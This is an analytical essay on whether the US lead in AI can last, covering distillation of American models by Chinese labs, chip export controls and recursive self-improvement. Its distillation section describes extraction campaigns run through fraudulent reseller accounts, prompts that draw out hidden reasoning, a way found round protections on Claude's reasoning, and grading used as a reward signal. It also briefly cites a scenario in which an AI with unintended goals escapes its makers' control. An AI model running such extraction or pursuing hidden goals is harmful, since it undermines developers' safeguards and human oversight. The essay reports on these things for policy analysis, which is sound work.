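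Whether DeepSeek also copied directly from OpenAI's models is still in dispute. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. When R1 came out, David Sacks claimed "substantial evidence" of distillation. OpenAI at first said only that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, as Liu (2026) reports in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* Arbel and Tokson add that V3 repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the web was full of ChatGPT's answers by then and a model trained on web pages could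 pick them up without deliberate distillation.

The NSA, CISA and FBI state in their September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models that DeepSeek used distilled data to train both V3 and R1. Their list of source models fits the original R1 badly, because eight of the 12, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after R1, and o1 isn't listed. The later models can only have helped with updates, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have contributed to the original V3 and R1.

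Since OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, DeepSeek probably had to develop the reinforcement learning itself. Answers from American models may still have improved the base model or saved money. The famous cost of R1, about $6 million, doesn't show whether they did, because it comes from the technical report on V3 and, as the agencies point out, leaves out the true cost of any data that DeepSeek took from American models. Abiri contrasts the figure with roughly $100 million for American competitors but accepts that the full cost of development was probably much higher.

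### Distillation on an industrial scale

A developer that distils a rival's model, training its own on the rival's answers, gets the behaviour it asks for, such as worked solutions, computer code or plans, but not the training method behind it. Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. But it is quick. By November 2024, two months after OpenAI previewed o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.

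The most detailed accusations against Chinese companies are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

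DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produced training data similar to the reasoning that o1 keeps hidden. It also had Claude grade answers so that DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Some requests asked for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer users away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using an American model to make a Chinese one comply better with Chinese censorship, which suggests that a follower can copy the leader's skills without adopting its norms.

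Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies' observations. Outsiders can't inspect the logs. Anthropic returned to the subject in September with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). By then it was accusing at least seven laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and over 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It also claimed that Moonshot had secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as its own model's.

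None of the three laboratories accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. China's Commerce Ministry said that American officials' accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). At a July meeting in Chengdu, Reuters reports, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Companies everywhere do use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but the American complaint is about taking a competitor's outputs through false accounts and against its terms of service.

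Observers disagree widely about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies catch up. The security agencies call it the core of those companies' development strategy, and an American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, which supports sanctions on the companies, concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure the gain from any distillation campaign.

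The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained by copying. The Shanghai team retrained a large model on 10,750 examples, so even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been useful. Alibaba's 151 million may include a lot of ordinary work, since Anthropic says the company also used Claude to build its internal training systems.

The role of distillation in Kimi K3 is also disputed. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claims, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The agencies stated in September that Moonshot had trained it on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5. But Moonshot released K3 five weeks after Fable 5's public release, which is enough time to improve a nearly finished model and far too little to build one. Distillation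 seems to save time for developers who were already capable, but nobody has published an estimate of how many months.

A follower that depends on distillation has trouble overtaking the leader, because it learns from what the leader has already released. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. Distillation may help explain both why American leads are short and why the United States keeps regaining them.

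### Defences and their limits

American companies try to detect distillers by their patterns of use, such as thousands of variations on one request from accounts that share a payment method. Anthropic has also tightened checks on new accounts and shares its findings with other laboratories. In September, the security agencies recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that sanctions and trade blacklisting "will be on the table" where distillation amounts to theft. Penalties are necessary, according to Just Security, because companies that distil successfully now face almost no consequences. Beijing has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale,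 2026).

There is only slight evidence that the defences slow distillers down. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found its protections too hard to break and turned to Opus 4.6, which was four months older than Fable 5. If companies can protect at least their newest models, distillers will have to learn from older ones, and their lag should grow. But the agencies say Moonshot got data from Fable 5, and Anthropic says Moonshot found a way round the protections on Claude's hidden reasoning. The campaigns Anthropic reported in September were also far larger than those of February. Martindale adds that laboratories can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than a direct campaign.

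Reuters found that Chinese developers have asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection. This suggests that the pressure has made them more cautious, but not that it has slowed them down.

Anyone who can question a model can record its answers, so the leader can't stop this kind of copying completely without restricting access. Most of the accounts that Moonshot used for its customers' questions were in Singapore and Japan, where American companies want to sell. If a lead is supposed to spread American values through foreign users, strict limits on access would slow that spread as well as the copying.

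### Whether speed lengthens a lead

Abiri uses these leaks to attack the "durable lead assumption" behind the argument that a country should drop safety rules so that its companies can "win first and tidy up later". That plan makes sense only if a burst of speed opens a gap that rivals can't quickly close. Its supporters expect the gap to last because frontier data centres cost billions, export controls keep the best chips from rivals, and customers find it hard to switch platforms.

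Abiri reports that the American lead on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, and that the lead on a mathematics benchmark fell from 24.3 percentage points to 1.6 during 2024. That year, American companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in AI and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. Abiri thinks the lead may have shrunk mainly because the same ability keeps getting cheaper. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, and the price of running a model fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

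These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Percentages on Arena depend on an arbitrary zero point, and the mathematics gap may have closed partly because the best models were already solving nearly all the problems. The Arena figures also stop a month after the release of R1, when the lag on Epoch's index was at its shortest. Cheaper training helps a follower match the leader's earlier models, but the leader can use the same savings to build better ones. This explains why no capability stays exclusive for long, but it doesn't show that the follower will catch up. Abiri's conclusion does hold in a narrower form. Gaining a few months is unlikely to produce a lead of several years, so it is a poor reason to abandon safety rules.

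Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that racing ahead may speed competitors up instead of leaving them behind. Suppose the leader reaches some level of ability at date T and copying takes d months, so the follower gets there at T + d. If the leader arrives six months earlier, so does the follower, and the lag is still d. But the gap in ability grows, because the leader improves more during those d months. With a copying time of six months, the gap would have been three ECI points when the frontier was rising by six points a year, and it would be seven at the current rate of 14.

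Faster progress alone doesn't lengthen a lead measured in months, and it shortens the lead only if copying also gets quicker. Some suggest that o1 made copying quicker by moving the contest from computing power, where the United States was far ahead, to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. If so, the effect was temporary, since the lag on Epoch's index grew from one month to eight over the next 14 months. The claim that speed doesn't lengthen a lead also assumes that the follower has what it needs to build the copy. If each generation takes far more compute than the last, copying will take longer.

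### Lithography and stealth

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, and Arbel and Tokson name the best counterexamples to their own argument, extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft. The lithography machines, all made by the Dutch company ASML, use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that reflect very little radar back to the observer.

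The United States led in stealth aircraft because they were hard to build, not because the science was secret. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published the theory of how edges scatter radio waves, which the American company Lockheed later used to design the first stealth aircraft. Much of the knowledge needed to build them was tacit, meaning that engineers and technicians acquired it through practice and could not fully write it down. It was also tied to particular factories and suppliers, so a rival with the plans would still have had to recreate the industry behind them. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI is different because its advances spread through papers, programming interfaces and researchers whom competitors hire away.

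Their reply is convincing for a finished model, because a stolen copy of a model's parameters works exactly as well as the original, whereas someone who steals the plans for a lithography machine still has to build it. It is less convincing for the ability to make the next model, which depends on experienced teams and huge data centres. Anthropic's *2028* argues that better algorithms also depend on compute, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more. On that view, part of the leader's knowledge is tied to its data centres, much as ASML's is tied to its factories. Anthropic believes that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments closed off both distillation and China's illicit access to chips. It would benefit commercially from such measures, and even its estimate falls far short of the decades seen in lithography.

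Greater secrecy makes AI a little more like lithography, because followers can't read unpublished papers or distil a model they can't query. They can still learn what a new model can do from the developer's announcement or from customers, and for o1 this may have been the most useful thing to know. Withholding a model also costs its developer money. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but about two months later it was selling the similarly capable Fable 5. If the security agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot was collecting Fable 5's answers within another five weeks.

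## How much time an advantage in chips buys

A follower that knows how to build the leader's latest model still needs enough chips to build it. American companies have several times as much compute as Chinese ones. The strongest argument for a lasting American lead is that this difference could hold Chinese developers back by a year or two at each step, instead of a few months.

### Anthropic's argument

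Anthropic makes the fullest version of the argument in *2028*, its policy paper of May 2026. It calls compute the most important ingredient of AI, because most past gains in capability came simply from using more of it. Chinese factories can't make enough advanced chips, and American law stops Chinese companies from buying the best ones. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class researchers but thinks they have stayed close by getting round these limits through smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and distilling American models. If governments closed all these routes, Chinese laboratories would fall further behind. Distillation itself would become harder, since a laboratory needs a minimum of compute to use the answers it collects from American models.

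In the paper's favourable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Democracies use the time to set rules and norms for AI, and American products spread so widely that Chinese companies compete only in a narrow group of autocracies. In the other scenario, Washington leaves the gaps open, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and Beijing wins customers abroad with systems that are cheap and good enough.

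The paper doesn't show how a shortage of chips would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic writes only that locking in such a lead "may be possible", so the range is a judgement.

Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends. Its models compete with much cheaper Chinese ones, and it doesn't sell Claude in China, so tighter controls would hurt its rivals without reducing its own sales there. It also needs huge numbers of chips, and those that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to American buyers. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society essay, Graylin complains more broadly that the loudest believers in a decisive AI lead are laboratories and investors who want lighter regulation and more government money.

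Some of the evidence for the argument comes from China, though. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. A company that trails its competitors has an incentive to blame a shortage, but DeepSeek's complaint fits the production figures.

### Where the chip figures come from

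Anthropic reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Both numbers match McGuire's. He multiplied the performance of each company's future chips, taken from its public plans, by the number of chips he expected the company to make.

The 4% and 2% that Anthropic used come from his high estimate for Huawei, which is two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. He expected Nvidia to make 6.75 million and then about ten million. Huawei would make 40% as many chips as Nvidia in 2027 but only 2% as much computing power, because each chip is much weaker. In his median case, which is less favourable to China, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its computing power relative to Nvidia's falls from just under 3% in 2026 to 1% in 2027.

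Huawei's chips are weak largely because of export controls on chipmaking equipment. Without the most advanced lithography machines, China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, still relies on a generation of technology that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at two quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

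China also lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI calls it the key bottleneck and estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company uses only Chinese-made memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 1% of its American competitors' computing capacity.

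Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese laboratories can use chips that they bought legally in earlier years and chips that they smuggle or rent. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times the total compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. It credits the estimate to "one study", which its text doesn't name.

An elevenfold advantage is plausible given other estimates. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American advantage at roughly ten times in May 2025, before any such tightening. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated an advantage of 21 to 49 times for chips made in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The advantage across all chips in use is probably smaller, because China still has those it bought earlier.

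### From a compute ratio to a delay

A deliberately simple model can turn a compute ratio into a delay. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and uses all of it to reach a new level of capability. Better methods then reduce the compute needed for that level by a factor of g every year. After t years, the requirement has fallen by a factor of g^t, and the follower can meet it once g^t equals R. The delay in years is therefore

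t = ln R / ln g.

If the follower's compute also grows by a factor of h a year, the delay is ln R / (ln g + ln h). The table gives the delay for R = 11.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Delay if the follower's compute stays fixed | Delay if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 months | 16 months |
| 6 | 16 months | 12 months |
| 16 | 10 months | 8 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 6 months |

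With fixed compute, Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months requires g to be between 11 (for 12 months) and 3.3 (for 24 months). The available figures don't settle whether it is. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell tenfold in two years, which implies a factor of about 3.2 a year, but part of that fall came from cheaper chips. The price of running a model fell 280-fold in 23 months, which implies a factor of about 19 a year. But running a model isn't the same as training one, and competition may have cut prices faster than costs fell.

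The observed lag implies an even higher g. RAND estimates that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, and Epoch puts China's average lag at seven months. With those figures, the formula gives a g of about 52, or about 26 if China's compute was doubling every year. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's claim, because the United States led by well under a year even with that advantage in compute.

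Anthropic can reasonably answer that a follower that distils the leader's models needs less compute than one that works alone, so ending distillation would lower g. A national total may also count a data centre as American when a Chinese laboratory rents its chips, in which case the true ratio was below ten. The prediction of 12 to 24 months depends on how much distillation and foreign chips have helped Chinese laboratories, which nobody has measured well.

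The delay depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio R, so even large changes in R alter it only modestly. At g = 6, doubling the American advantage from 11 to 22 would add less than five months.

The model also treats each country as a single laboratory. If five American laboratories split their country's compute equally and two Chinese laboratories did the same, each American laboratory would have 4.4 times as much compute as each Chinese one. At g = 6, the delay would then be ten months instead of 16. Beijing could in principle shorten the lag by concentrating its chips in one or two companies. There is little sign of this so far, and Graylin describes Chinese laboratories as competing fiercely with each other to survive.

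Countries also need chips to run AI models, which the delay doesn't account for. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on how much compute a country has to run them. A follower might match the leader's model but have the compute to run far fewer copies. This would limit how many foreign customers Chinese companies could serve from their own data centres, but not how many could run open-weight models themselves.

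### How chips reach Chinese developers

Smuggling gets the most attention. Anthropic notes that prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to City Journal, the researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smuggled chips provided about 10%, and perhaps as much as 40%, of China's AI training capacity in 2024. They expect smuggling to become China's main source of AI compute.

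The simple model suggests that stopping it would achieve less than these figures imply. If China lost 10% of its capacity, R would rise by a ninth, which would add less than a month to the lag at g = 6. A 40% loss would add three to four months.

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, because until November 2026 American law restricted the sale of chips but generally not remote access to them. A Chinese company could, for example, train its model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia that never entered China. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models in South-East Asia. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict remote access too, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

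China could also gain a great deal of compute through sales that Washington permits. In 2024, it legally imported around a million chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the controls, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. The Commerce Secretary estimated that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

The much stronger H200 became available to China after President Trump's announcement in December 2025. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing export applications case by case under a new rule (BIS 2026). The rule caps exports to China at half of American sales. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates this cap at about 890,000 chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that China could receive up to a million, which would provide about four times as much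 computing power as China could manufacture that year.

Sales on that scale would matter more than smuggling. If China bought four times what it produces at home, the American advantage in new chips would fall to a fifth of its size. If the ratio for all compute fell as far, the delay at g = 6 would shrink by nearly 11 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted H200 exports would leave the American advantage in chips made in 2026 at between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

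At first Beijing itself prevented this. On 22 April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia hadn't sold any H200s to China because the Chinese government hadn't let companies buy them, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. McGuire had earlier interpreted China's refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip as a negotiating tactic to get better ones, but the refusal could equally have been meant to guarantee customers for Huawei.

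The position may have changed since then. In November, a House committee said that the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline that CFR lists. The figure covers approvals, so it doesn't show how many chips reached China. American policy was mixed, since the same government was then preparing to restrict rented chips.

### The rule of November 2026

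Those restrictions took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said they were meant to stop companies from evading existing controls by using data centres in third countries. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere outside the United States provides a company headquartered in China with more advanced computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far less than frontier training uses. The largest data centre in McGuire's comparison held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s.

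In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expects the rule to count data centres together if they share work over a network, so an operator can't escape it by splitting one large service among several sites. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

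Operators that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will decide case by case, so it could still let much of the business continue.

The effects on Chinese developers are uneven. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on foreign data centres, while others combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. If Moonshot loses all foreign compute, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source estimated that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. On the company's recent schedule,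 it would have come out in January.

Z.ai had planned to release its own flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. The new rule can't have caused much of that delay, because it had only just taken effect and existing providers still had three months to apply for licences. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on better protection against distillation, and thought the computing restrictions could postpone the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

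These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and a developer whose model is late may find it convenient to blame Washington. But if the estimate for Kimi K4 is right, the model will be about five or six months late. Kimi K3 trailed American models by four to five months when it came out. If K4 would otherwise have arrived with the same gap, it will now trail by nine to 11 months, slightly short of the lead Anthropic hoped for. Another Chinese laboratory could release something better in the meantime.

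Chinese AI companies are already adapting to the chip controls. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has tried to rent more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Renting in Europe only partly avoids the controls, because large rentals there also require a licence. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which the company says performs like models three or four times its size. If such claims hold up, more efficient models will make up for part of the chip shortage the controls cause.

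### The case against the controls

Graylin doubts that denying chips to China can preserve an American lead. He writes that estimates of the gap fell from 12–14 months to about two or three while Washington steadily tightened its controls. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes an even larger fall. Some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, and by July 2026 it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Chow writes for the South China Morning Post, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the two companies whose new models prompted the claim.

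On Epoch's index, the gap narrowed less than either account suggests, and it was wider in the spring of 2026 than in January 2025. The timing also doesn't show that the controls failed. Before they began, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If China could still buy a fifth of the world's AI chips and American companies bought the rest, the United States would have four times as much compute as China. At g = 6, the delay would then be nine months, compared with 16 months at a ratio of 11. On these assumptions, the controls could be adding about seven months to the delay even while other forces narrow the gap.

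A shortage of money may also hold Chinese companies back. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lack both chips and capital. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. McGuire thinks Chinese cloud companies spend little mainly because they can't get chips. If he is right, Chinese companies would invest much more once the controls were lifted. But the United States would keep part of its advantage even without controls if capital is a separate limit.

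A more troubling objection is that the controls may have changed what Chinese developers build. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies programmers make of a project to work on it themselves. Around major American policy events, projects associated with China gained an extra 0.143 forks per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to methods that save compute.

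Jin and colleagues present this as an association, not as proof that the controls caused the change. China was promoting open-source software long before 2022, and its AI industry was growing quickly anyway. In addition, forks measure interest in a project, not progress at the frontier.

The mechanism is still plausible, because a developer that can't rely on foreign chips or closed foreign models has good reason to use models it can run and alter itself, and to look for cheaper ways of training them. In the simple model, the controls would then raise both R and g. The delay is 12 months whether both are 6 or both are 11, so better methods would have cancelled out a near-doubling of the American advantage.

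Anthropic argues that discovering better methods takes compute, which is probably true of methods that need large experiments to test. But DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, both known for their efficiency, on weakened Nvidia chips, so a shortage of compute doesn't prevent all progress on methods.

Chip export controls could make it harder for the United States to spread its values even if they lengthen China's lag. If the controls have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models, the United States may have lost some of its influence over which models the rest of the world uses.

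### What could put China ahead

China's clearest advantage is electricity. Graylin writes that it adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Cheap power helps a country that has to use less efficient chips, since it can afford to run more of them. But power can't replace missing chips. Electricity would decide the contest only if American companies had more chips than they could power, or if China could make enough chips of its own.

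China seems unlikely to make enough chips before the end of the decade. Epoch AI concludes that China's growing production of high-bandwidth memory won't let Huawei catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Nvidia's advantage in memory supply should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing per unit of memory will grow over the same period. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

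Chinese developers can reduce their dependence on Nvidia. VOA reports that Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether such systems can run reliably through the long training runs that a leading model needs. Chan, also quoted by VOA, expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the shift away from Nvidia could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that strict bans will eventually weaken American leadership in AI. If Huawei's systems succeed, the United States will have gained a few years but used up much of its leverage.

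Talent gives China a more realistic way to take the lead, because researchers can develop new ideas without new factories. China produces about half of the world's AI researchers, by Graylin's figures, and publishes more than 40% of papers on AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at leading AI conferences in 2022. A Chinese researcher might find a method efficient enough to outweigh the American advantage in chips.

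If American companies have 11 times as much compute, a Chinese laboratory would need a method that uses compute more than 11 times as efficiently to move ahead. It would also have to keep the method secret. Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed papers with their major models, and Graylin expects American companies to quickly use most of these advances in their own models. An American company that learned the method could apply it with far more chips, so a Chinese lead based on the method would probably be even shorter than the American leads have been.

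## Whether self-improving AI could make a short lead decisive

Self-improving AI is the main exception to the argument that leads are too short to spread anyone's values. Copying and chip supply determine how many months the follower needs to catch up, but not how much the leader can do in that time. If AI systems took over AI research and worked much faster than people, a leader seven months ahead might make years of progress before its rival reached the leader's starting point.

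In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. For this to make a short lead decisive, it would have to turn a small lead into a very large one. The leader would then have to use that lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all rivals.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

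In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a vastly superhuman AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate the world. He argued that this depends on how the leading project's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days or weeks, a lead of a few months is enough, because the leader finishes before the next project starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

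*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, applies the idea to the United States and China. An American company automates its own research with a Chinese rival close behind. The story splits when evidence emerges that the company's best model has goals its makers didn't intend. In one ending the Americans press on and lose control of their AI, and in the other they slow down and supervise it more closely.

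Forethought, a research organisation, has applied similar reasoning to whole economies to study whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If AI makes economic growth accelerate, a country that starts somewhat ahead could end up producing most of the world's output without conquering anyone.

### Three growth curves

Suppose the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, always seven months later. The gap in ability between them at any moment is then the amount the leader has improved over the previous seven months.

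If the leader's and follower's capabilities both double every four months, a seven-month lead keeps the leader's capability at 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times the follower's, however long the contest lasts.

Capability might instead follow 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a date at which the curve becomes vertical. Ord describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that produces this curve. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. With a follower seven months behind, the ratio is

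1 + 7 / (T − t),

with T − t in months. It starts small and grows without limit.

Growth might also level off, either because AI reaches some ceiling or because each improvement gets harder to find. The leader would then slow first, and the follower would narrow the gap. The table assumes that capability doubles every four months at the start and then flattens along an S-curve.

| How capability grows | Ratio of leader to follower at successive dates |
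|---|---|
| Doubles every four months | 3.4 at every date |
| Follows 1/(T − t) | 1.6 twelve months before T, 3.3 three months before, 8 one month before |
| Levels off | 2.2 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling, 1.3 a year later, 1.04 two years later |

China is seven months behind throughout, so we can infer little about the balance of ability from the lag unless we also know which curve the two countries are on.

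The ratios make most sense if capability means the amount of research work a country's AI can do. They shouldn't be read as "eight times as intelligent" because, as Ord points out, there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another.

People who expect a short lead to become decisive assume that growth will resemble 1/(T − t) for long enough to matter, and that the follower can't skip stages by copying the leader. Anthropic's warning that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the conditions of the competition fits this view.

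Arbel and Tokson expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns. They argue that unless the returns are exponential, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. But if the follower moves along the same growth curve as the leader, only later, exponential growth keeps the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's constant, and the ratio rises only if growth is faster than exponential. A follower that starts seven months late would also fall further behind in absolute ability for as long as growth kept accelerating.

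Graylin's argument relies more on copying by competitors. He expects advanced AI to be a rapidly evolving ecosystem that they "can and will replicate". This describes the past few years well, but it is less certain to hold for a company that keeps its best models to itself and uses them mainly to build the next ones.

### Why the curve probably won't become vertical

Ord thinks the 1/(T − t) curve is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because progress comes in rounds. AI helps build a better system, developers deploy it, and it helps build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite improvement, so the curve may get very steep but can't become vertical.

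Rounds of AI improvement currently vary greatly in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced lithography takes decades, developing a better method of initial training takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. Ord expects the quick improvements to run out if the slower ones don't keep up. He finds it plausible that progress would start at today's human pace, accelerate as AI took over the research, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off.

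A short lead could still matter in this sequence. If the doubling time fell from four months to one and stayed there for at least seven months, the follower would be behind by a factor of 2^7, or 128. If both countries faced the same ceiling, the ratio would then fall back towards 1 as they approached it. In this example, the leader's overwhelming advantage is temporary, so the outcome depends on how long the fast period lasts and what the leader can do before it ends.

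### How much research AI already does

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) collects AI companies' figures on how far they have automated their own research and development. Its unusually wide range of authors includes the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

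These are companies' reports about their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Having AI do a large share of the work also doesn't speed up research proportionally, because a laboratory that can produce code with almost no effort still has to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress.

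Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate how close the process is to sustaining itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

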